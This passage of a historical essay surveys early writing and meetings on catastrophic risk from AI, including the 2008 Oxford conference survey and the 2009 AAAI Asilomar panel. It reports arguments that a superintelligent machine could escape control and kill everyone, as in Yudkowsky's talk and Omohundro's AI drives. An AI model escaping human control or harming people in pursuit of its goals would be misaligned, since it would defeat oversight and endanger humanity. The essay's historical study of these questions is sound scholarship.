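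A week after the Summit, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, held its workshop in Bethesda, near Washington. The Kurzweil Library's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* lists Goertzel, de Garis, Stan Franklin and the IBM researcher Sam Adams among the speakers. Most of the speakers wanted to build general AI, and the themes were technical.

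IOS Press published the proceedings, edited by Goertzel and Wang, as *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). The volume contains a seven-page panel discussion, *How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?* (Yudkowsky, Medina and colleagues, 2006), whose six participants included de Garis and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram. So Yudkowsky had discussed safety in person with people trying to build AGI, and an academic publisher had printed the discussion.

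*seminal singularity and agi events* (2006), a blog post describing both meetings, says that the speakers had mostly developed their ideas alone and did not share a vocabulary, especially on the singularity side. This fits the written record, in which authors kept repeating points others had already made.

The Singularity Institute held a second Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, where Omohundro spoke about self-improving machines. Other speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Well-known AI researchers were willing to appear at these events, but they did not necessarily share the organisers' worries. The Summits produced recordings and transcripts but no peer-reviewed proceedings.

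### Memphis, March 2008

The first full conference on artificial general intelligence attracted more established researchers. The programme for AGI-08 (2008) lists 31 talks, excluding panels and posters. John Laird spoke about Soar, a long-running attempt to model human thought in one program, and the philosopher John Pollock described his own design for an intelligent agent. Peter Stone, a prominent researcher on robots and machine learning, co-wrote another paper. Only one of the 31 titles, Ronald Arkin's on how to restrain military robots, is plainly about preventing harm.

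The organisers of AGI-08 (2008) kept the wider questions for a workshop after the main conference. On the workshop page, they complained that people at earlier futurist meetings had not always known enough about the technical work. The page lists ten talks. De Garis spoke about his "artilect war" and Omohundro about the drives of AI systems, but other talks covered open-source software, utopia and consciousness, so perhaps a fifth of the workshop was about catastrophe. Even so, people who wanted to build AGI could hear the case that it was dangerous without going to a separate event.

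The organisers planned another such workshop for 2009. In the call for papers, included in the AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* (2009), they blamed films such as *Terminator* for giving the public a "highly skewed view of AI" and asked how to encourage people to weigh the benefits as well as the risks.

### Oxford, July 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. The James Martin Institute, also at Oxford, co-sponsored it, according to Ronald Bailey's first report on the conference for the magazine Reason, *TEOTWAWKI!* ("the end of the world as we know it"). The organisers wanted to increase academic interest in what the Future of Humanity Institute called a "neglected area". They launched Bostrom and Cirkovic's book on the opening evening.

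Of the 21 lectures listed for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, only one, by Yudkowsky, had AI as its main subject. Three were about asteroids, comets and exploding stars, and two were about nuclear weapons. The other speakers included an insurance expert and a physicist from CERN, but nobody who taught AI at a university.

Yudkowsky spoke for 50 minutes on the Sunday morning. According to Bailey's account in Reason, *The End of Humanity*, he told people from other fields that an AI running a million times faster than a brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow. He thought that existing computers were already powerful enough to run such an AI and that researchers did not know how to program it. He said that an AI disaster, unlike a war, would leave people no time to fight back, nowhere to hide and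 no second attempt.

Yudkowsky told the audience that money and regulation would not easily solve the problem, and recommended mathematical research on friendly AI. Bailey called this advice "somewhat self-serving", since Yudkowsky's own institute did such research. Bailey also had a possible conflict of interest, because the Future of Humanity Institute had paid for his travel.

A talk by Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg dealt with how far anyone should trust very small probabilities. They argued that a scientist who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance if the calculation is sound, as their abstract in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) explains. In symbols, with X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

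P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose physicists put the risk from an experiment at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that their argument is flawed, and in that case the risk is one in 10,000. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of one in 10 million, 100 times the original figure. The test case for this reasoning was the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's new particle accelerator. Nobody had a comparable calculation for AI, but the same reasoning would apply to any claimed proof that an intelligence explosion was practically impossible.

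The conference also brought together people whose connections are hard to see in published work. Hughes, whom Hibbard had wanted as a speaker at the Summit, lectured on habits of mind that distort predictions of doom or utopia. His institute, IEET, described Bostrom and Cirkovic as part of the institute in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008). Hanson, who would debate Yudkowsky online later that year, spoke on social collapse.

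On 21 July many of the participants stayed for a workshop with policymakers. In his opening summary Bostrom mentioned AI as one of the book's subjects. Tickell (2008), *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists six main recommendations to the British government, none of which mentions AI. They deal with nuclear material, biotechnology, climate and food legislation, and better planning and forecasting. For those subjects the participants could name a treaty, a bill or a type of material to control, but they could not yet do this for AI.

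### The participants' survey

During the conference, the organisers used an informal survey to ask people for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The AI question was about the "total killed by superintelligent AI". The table gives the median answers.

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
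|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

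AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, at 5 per cent. It was also the only risk for which the estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same. The participants evidently thought that a superintelligent machine able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas they thought nuclear war was only a tenth as likely to cause extinction as to kill a billion people. Such ratios may not reflect any one participant's view, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

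Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people replied, although they plotted the individual answers as dots. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and this could have raised the median considerably. For example, if five people answered 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 per cent, the median would be 5 per cent. If two others left the question blank because they thought the risk was zero, the median of all seven would be 2 per cent.

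Participants in Oxford chose which questions to skip. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how a 2023 survey of AI researchers avoided part of this problem by assigning questions to participants at random, so the people who got each question were a fair sample of everyone taking part.

A bigger difficulty is that people had also chosen to come. In a profession of 1,000 people, 50 might put the risk at 10 per cent and 950 at 0.1 per cent. If half of the worried group and one in a hundred of the others attended a conference on catastrophe, there would be 25 worried people and about 10 unworried ones. Even if everyone there replied to a survey, the median answer would be 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in the whole profession. In a small group, a few absent or talkative people can also shift the result.

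Most of the people at the Oxford conference were not AI experts either. Many knew more about asteroids, epidemics or nuclear weapons, and for some, Yudkowsky's lecture may have been most of what they had heard about superintelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say whether people filled in the survey before or after the lecture.

The 5 per cent figure is also ambiguous. It could combine a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligent machine by 2100 with a 10 per cent chance that the machine then kills everyone, or a 10 per cent chance of the first with a 50 per cent chance of the second. Someone with the first view has more reason to want safety research soon, while someone with the second might prefer to wait. Asked for advice to policymakers, some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, and others wanted crash programmes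 to get them into the right hands first.

Sandberg's blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), published four days after the conference, listed superintelligence among the participants' top concerns, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons and disasters that nobody had thought of. Sandberg also warned that asking people for likelihoods invites bias, politics and confusion between how probable something is and how much it worries them. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary, a *New Scientist* article classed AI as a risk that remained unquantifiable. That is a fairer description than any figure in the table. The survey is good evidence that people who studied other catastrophes were taking AI seriously by 2008, but it cannot show what AI researchers thought.

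### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel of AI researchers, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In the first such review by the field's main society, AAAI asked the panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the long-term future of AI. The terms of reference included machines that surpass human intelligence.

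The 25 members named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and others among the best-known people in the field. Several had already come across the subject. Oren Etzioni had worked with Weld on the 1994 paper about the first law of robotics, and Diana Spears had published her work on verifying learning agents as Diana Gordon. Thrun had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, and Stone was the co-author from Memphis. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Goertzel were not members.

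The panel split into three groups, on long-term concerns, nearer problems, and ethics and law. After months of email and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering, and the chairs liked the comparison but did not think AI was as urgent. The biologists had been dealing with a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. Six members presented the study in a one-hour session at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, on 15 July 2009.

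In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman summarised the panel's findings in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. But they agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different types, which might show how likely each was and what it would lead to.

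The long-term group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But apart from the remark about slow progress, the interim report does not give their reasons, and it does not estimate the likelihood. It is odd to reassure the public that something is unlikely while recommending research to find out how likely it is. The report is therefore much better evidence of what leading AI researchers believed in 2009 than of whether they were right. Horvitz chose the group's members, so the report, like the Oxford survey, does not reflect a random sample of the profession.

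The panel spent much of its effort on nearer-term problems, including privacy, legal liability, and computer viruses that might learn about their victims and act on what they learned. It attributed the fear of catastrophe mostly to laypeople, futurists and science-fiction writers. Selman later gave the same explanation in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, recalling that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist.

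The chairs had not issued a final report by August 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim one, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a collection on the singularity. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project of that name, a long-term series of reviews of AI's effects on society, to the panel. By 2014, according to Selman, many AI researchers had changed their minds about how urgent the issue was, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

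## Why so little was written: the explanations compared

AI researchers who shared the AAAI panel's scepticism had little reason to write about catastrophe. Other explanations for the shortage concern AI itself, universities or, in one case, how people counted the writing. These explanations overlap, so it helps to set out what one would expect to find if each were right.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
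|---|---|
| The subject was premature. | Little writing until machines improved, and a rise afterwards |
| Researchers feared for their reputations. | Writing mostly by people with secure careers, or with no academic career to lose |
| No discipline, journal or funder took charge of the question. | Isolated works in unrelated places, and growth once posts and money appeared |
| Nobody could estimate the risk, and people misjudged it. | Similar neglect of other hazards that have no statistical record |
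| The main authors did not publish in journals. | Plenty of writing, but outside academic venues |
| Bibliographers defined the subject too narrowly. | Many overlooked works on computers and catastrophe in neighbouring fields |

### Nothing to study, and a record of failed promises

Nobody before 2008 could examine an artificial general intelligence, and AI researchers had often promised too much. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, hoped for significant progress in one summer. People who wrote about superhuman machines had a mixed record too. Chalmers (2010) recalls in *The Singularity* that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that a 1996 article by Yudkowsky predicted the singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the article "obsolete".

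Yudkowsky attributed AI's bad name to the promises its researchers had made, rather than to the difficulty of the problem. Building a star is difficult too, he wrote, but nobody laughs at astronomers, because they never promised to build one. He compared researchers who had expected a neural network to be "intelligent" with alchemists who expected to make gold from lead. Both knew what they wanted but could not explain why their method should produce it. The example has aged badly, since neural networks are the basis of the later advances in AI, but in 2006 it fairly described how the field had lost its credibility.

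A critic could also accept that the problem was important but think it was too early to work on it. SIAI replied to this kind of objection in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010). It admitted that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, but argued that past failures did not prove it would never arrive, and that researchers now had better hardware, more data and more money than their predecessors. With so much at stake, SIAI thought it best to allow for the possibility.

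They also listed work that people could start at once. Researchers could begin with models such as the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and gradually extend them to less idealised conditions. Weld and Etzioni's softbot and Gordon's learning agents had already shown that researchers could study parts of the problem on 1990s computers.

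The lack of machines explains why nobody had data, but it explains the lack of theory much less well. Chalmers agreed that the machines were a long way off. He wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He still wrote 59 pages on the subject, because his argument needed such machines only within centuries. Turing had defended early speculation in 1950, in a passage that Burden and colleagues quote. He conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, but thought conjectures important because "they suggest useful lines of research".

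### Science fiction and the fear of ridicule

Chalmers suggested that academics might have resisted the topic of the singularity because of its "highly speculative flavor." He introduced this explanation with "perhaps" and gave no examples of researchers who had kept quiet.

Researchers might have feared being taken for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Many people who discussed superhuman machines held this view. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer introduces Yudkowsky alongside the geneticist Francis Collins, whom he mentions for believing that Jesus rose from the dead. The interviewer also admits that an earlier interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. A young computer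 scientist who published on superhuman machines could expect similar assumptions.

The people who did publish partly fit this explanation. Wiener, Good, Minsky and Rees were famous enough to survive some ridicule, and Yudkowsky had no academic position to lose. But Weld and Etzioni named their paper after a law from science fiction, and Gordon put Borgs and Berserkers in the title of hers. Etzioni and Gordon later sat on the AAAI panel, so the papers did not obviously harm their careers. However, these papers dealt with small programs and used technical methods, and colleagues might have been less kind about a paper on human extinction.

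The explanation from fear also assumes that people knew about the subject they were avoiding. In a May 2011 phone conversation, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed SIAI's achievements with Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn thought SIAI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". This is one man's impression, but it suggests that some people did not write about the subject because they did not know about it.

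### A question that belonged to nobody

Before 2005, someone who wanted to study AI catastrophe had no equivalent of the colleagues, journals and telescopes available to an astronomer who studies asteroid impacts. Yudkowsky thought that the necessary knowledge existed but was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and other subjects, and that no curriculum brought it together. A student would have had to learn several disciplines with little hope of a job in any of them.

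The reading list in the 2010 SIAI paper shows how little attention any discipline had given the question. It recommends six works. Two are journal articles, by Bostrom and Matheny, on human extinction in general. The other four focus on advanced machines or minds and appeared in conference volumes and edited collections. SIAI described itself as "too small" to do all the necessary research and hoped to start programmes that others would continue.

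Universities had sometimes hosted meetings on superintelligent machines. Chalmers notes that Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and well-known author, organised symposia on the subject at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Hofstadter and both universities were respected, but Chalmers's list of academic discussions includes only one publication by Hofstadter, from 2005. A symposium lasts a day or two, and the participants then return to their paid work.

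Funders became interested later. According to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, GiveWell thought the topic worth examining because the stakes were high and it seemed to be getting little attention.

This explanation may itself need explaining. AI researchers already had a professional association, journals and public funding that they could have used to study the subject. If they didn't use them because they thought the subject premature or embarrassing, then the lack of an owner was a result of those attitudes as well as a cause of the thin literature. Still, a subject with no academic posts can remain absent from universities after the original reason has gone.

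### A risk without statistics

Yudkowsky called AI the hardest of the Oxford volume's risks to discuss. It had neither a record of past events, as asteroids do, nor well-tested models like those physicists can apply to their experiments. He added that many errors of judgement get worse when people have little information, so people are most likely to misjudge the risks they have the least evidence about. He concluded that the lack of numbers made AI more worrying.

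In a companion chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Yudkowsky observed that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Even greedy corporations and reckless scientists need a world to pursue their aims in. The people who caused a catastrophe would therefore probably be surprised by it, and he feared that they might include AI developers who wrongly believed they understood their machines.

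Yudkowsky was explaining why people misjudge the danger, which does not by itself explain why they wrote so little. People who think the answer is obvious have no reason to investigate, and those who think it unknowable may have nothing that a journal would print. A LessWrong discussion, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, illustrates the second problem. One participant said that the risk could be broken into smaller parts, but that the estimates for the parts would still be guesses to the nearest order of magnitude. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things to happen, each with a probability of anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent. The chance of all three then lies between 0.0027 and 2.7 per cent, a range too wide to settle most arguments about policy.

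Another participant wanted something more modest from SIAI, formulas that would let readers compare AI with other dangers using their own numbers. The reply was that many other existential risks had no numbers either. That is a problem for the explanation, because some of those risks had large literatures. Errors of judgement can also make people worry too much. After decades of films about killer robots, an AI catastrophe is easier to imagine than a supervolcano, which could have encouraged people to write about AI risk.

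### Authors who did not need journals

In early 2011, SIAI still had no paper in an established peer-reviewed journal. A LessWrong contributor who had recently urged it to write for journals then argued the opposite in a post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that texts on websites seemed to have received more attention and done more good than journal articles, which took a lot of time, money and expertise. He added that editors disliked novelty, that reviewers had biases, and that it was easier to influence academics who already knew how to publish, as the researcher Carl Shulman was doing.

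One commenter had some evidence for the first reason. He had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, a leading philosophy department, whose introduction listed three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. The dissertation discussed the last at greater length than the other two. Even so, he wanted SIAI to publish in journals.

Others defended peer review on its merits. One wrote that a paper usually improves a great deal when its author has to answer a detailed list of criticisms. Reviewers also stop authors from misrepresenting earlier work, which matters most to readers who don't know the field well enough to check for themselves. A commenter paraphrased a harsher view from a speaker at a conference on scepticism, who saw no reason to treat an unreviewed text differently from the ramblings of a crank. Someone replied that Grigori Perelman had posted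 his proof of a famous mathematical conjecture online without sending it to a journal. However, a forecast about superintelligence could not be checked line by line, as mathematicians could check Perelman's proof.

These posts date from 2011, so they show how SIAI's supporters justified its habits, not necessarily why it had formed them ten years earlier. Because of these habits, a philosopher who searched for the usual terms would have missed *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In that essay, Yudkowsky used "volition" for what people would want if they knew more, although moral philosophers had been discussing informed desires for decades under other names. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues were citing Rawls and telling readers that moral philosophers knew a similar approach as "reflective equilibrium".

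In 2012 the academic publisher Springer included Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* in a collection on the singularity. The chapter opens with the same warning as his 2006 draft, that people conclude too early that they understand AI. This time the venue was more conventional and brought in other kinds of reader. The volume printed a response by Colin Allen, one of the philosophers who had proposed the moral version of Turing's test.

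But SIAI's choices cannot explain why so little was written in the decades before it existed. Wiener wrote for *Science*, and Chalmers calls Good "an eminent academic". Hibbard worked at a university and had an academic publisher, and he pointed out in his reply to Yudkowsky that many respected AI researchers also used his framework, reinforcement learning. Still, few academics took up his work. Publishing every early manuscript in a journal would have made the literature more academic but no larger.

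### What the definitions leave out

Baum argued that people underestimate how much has been written about global catastrophe because the literature is scattered. The same could be true of AI if people who looked for works on superintelligence ignored earlier research on dangerous machines.

Safety engineering offers a better example than machine ethics, because most early machine ethics papers are about limited systems and local harm. In 1987 the computer scientist Alan Borning published "Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War" in *Communications of the ACM*, a central publication in computer science. He discussed false warnings of a Soviet attack, including one in 1979, when American warning computers displayed data from a training exercise as if it were real. The 2012 bibliography omits his article, although it was about computers that might help to kill hundreds of millions of people.

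A history of how people thought computers might cause a global catastrophe should include work on nuclear warning computers. Leslie counted computer control of nuclear weapons among the dangers of computing, and Wiener's worst case was a machine in charge of starting a nuclear war. A history of ideas about superintelligence can leave this work out, because the warning computers did not learn or plan, and nobody feared that they would become more intelligent than their operators. The literature on superintelligence remains small under any reasonable definition.

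Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, makes less difference to the total. Later writers on AI risk did overlook a 1960 article by Wiener, who founded the field, but much of cybernetics concerned ordinary control systems and the nervous system. Counting all of it would repeat the mistake of counting all of machine ethics.

### Critical histories of the community

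Some critics have studied the people who wrote about AI risk instead of counting their works. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. They argue that the movements have promoted the race to build AGI, even when their members warn about extinction. They would prefer developers to build systems with a limited purpose, which engineers can test.

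The early record supports part of this history. Many of the ideas circulated on the Extropians list, and SIAI originally set out to build the kind of machine it warned about. If academics saw the subject as one movement's cause, that would help explain why they stayed away. In 2023, the bioethicist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the argument lumps together people with incompatible politics and resembles a conspiracy theory.

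The label also fits some early authors badly. Wiener came to the subject through automation, Weld, Etzioni and Gordon through software, and Posner through law, all independently of the Extropians. An argument's origin also doesn't determine whether it is correct, so Omohundro's argument about a chess robot is equally convincing no matter who first discussed it or where.

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the later AI safety community produces knowledge and recruits members through the same activities: web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. SL4 and the first Singularity Summits had already combined discussion with recruitment. This helps explain why SIAI neglected journals, since an essay on a website could attract donors and volunteers who would never open *Minds and Machines*.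 It also gives outsiders reason for caution, because a group that recruits people through its arguments may lose touch with those who reject them. However, academic disciplines also recruit students through their ideas, and the SL4 archive contains plenty of disagreement.

Two more recent studies focus on the ideas. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, argues that speculation about AI feeds the academic study of existential hazards, corporate rhetoric, and "technophilic philosophies and social movements". That overlap is consistent with the explanation that academics feared ridicule, because a professor would have found it hard to study the hazards without seeming to join in the rhetoric and the movements.

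Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review the unstated assumptions behind claims that AI could cause extinction, and mention a speech to the European Parliament that echoed a public warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". The unstated premise in Good's argument had gone largely unexamined for decades. Politicians now repeat the claim and academic journals publish reviews of its assumptions, so the subject has critics it lacked when the people writing about it were mostly answering one another by email.

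### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Research on nuclear war shows that a lack of statistics does not keep people from studying a risk if they have other reasons to. Physicists, historians and defence departments studied nuclear war for decades, although nobody has statistics on wars between countries with large nuclear arsenals and people probably judge such wars no more calmly than they judge AI. But nuclear weapons already existed, so the comparison cannot show whether little was written about AI risk because no discipline covered it or because it was too early.

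The neglect of human extinction as a general subject is more helpful here. By 2002 governments had nuclear arsenals and astronomers were tracking asteroids, so it was not too early to ask how likely humanity was to survive all such dangers together. Bostrom still found very little scholarship on the question. Specialists studied their own hazards, and hardly anyone had the job of assessing the combined risk. This fits the view that research follows disciplines and funding. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's point about judgement, since nobody has lived through an extinction and people may find it hard to think about clearly.

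Nanotechnology seems to be an even closer comparison, but it carries little weight. The Future of Humanity Institute listed twice as many works on nanotechnology as on AI, but the two subjects are almost level if the misfiled works are moved to the AI heading. Self-copying nanomachines were as hypothetical as superintelligent machines and as popular with science fiction writers and transhumanists. But nanotechnology had the Foresight Institute to promote it, and chemists and engineers were doing government-funded work under the same name. A large gap would therefore have suggested that institutional support mattered more than how speculative or embarrassing a subject seemed.

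The best evidence comes from the years between 2008 and 2012. The yearly number of works in the 2012 bibliography more than doubled after 2007, before deep learning had its main successes. AI made some progress in those years, and IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But the people who started writing did not usually give this progress as their reason. Chalmers first heard the term "singularity" in 1997, and says an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to think about it further. By then, SIAI was running a programme for visiting fellows and planned to write more papers with outside researchers. Two of its staff, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), contributed a chapter on the intelligence explosion to the same Springer collection as Yudkowsky.

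Chalmers's article also gave other academics a respectable place to respond. He answered the 26 contributions to a symposium in a second article called *The Singularity*. Many of the contributions were not about risk, but the response suggests that a number of scholars were willing to write about superhuman machines once an eminent philosopher had done so and a journal had asked them. The symposium can't show whether embarrassment or the lack of a venue had mattered more, because the invitation removed both at once.

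Most of this growth came from philosophers and people connected with a few institutes. According to Selman, many AI researchers changed their minds about the danger only later, when machine perception began to work. The claim that the subject was premature therefore fits AI researchers much better than philosophers, who could have examined Good's argument without a working machine but had almost entirely ignored it since 1965. Even among AI researchers, better machines may not fully explain the change. Burden and colleagues think that the publicity for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, including praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, may have contributed to the surge in research and funding that followed.
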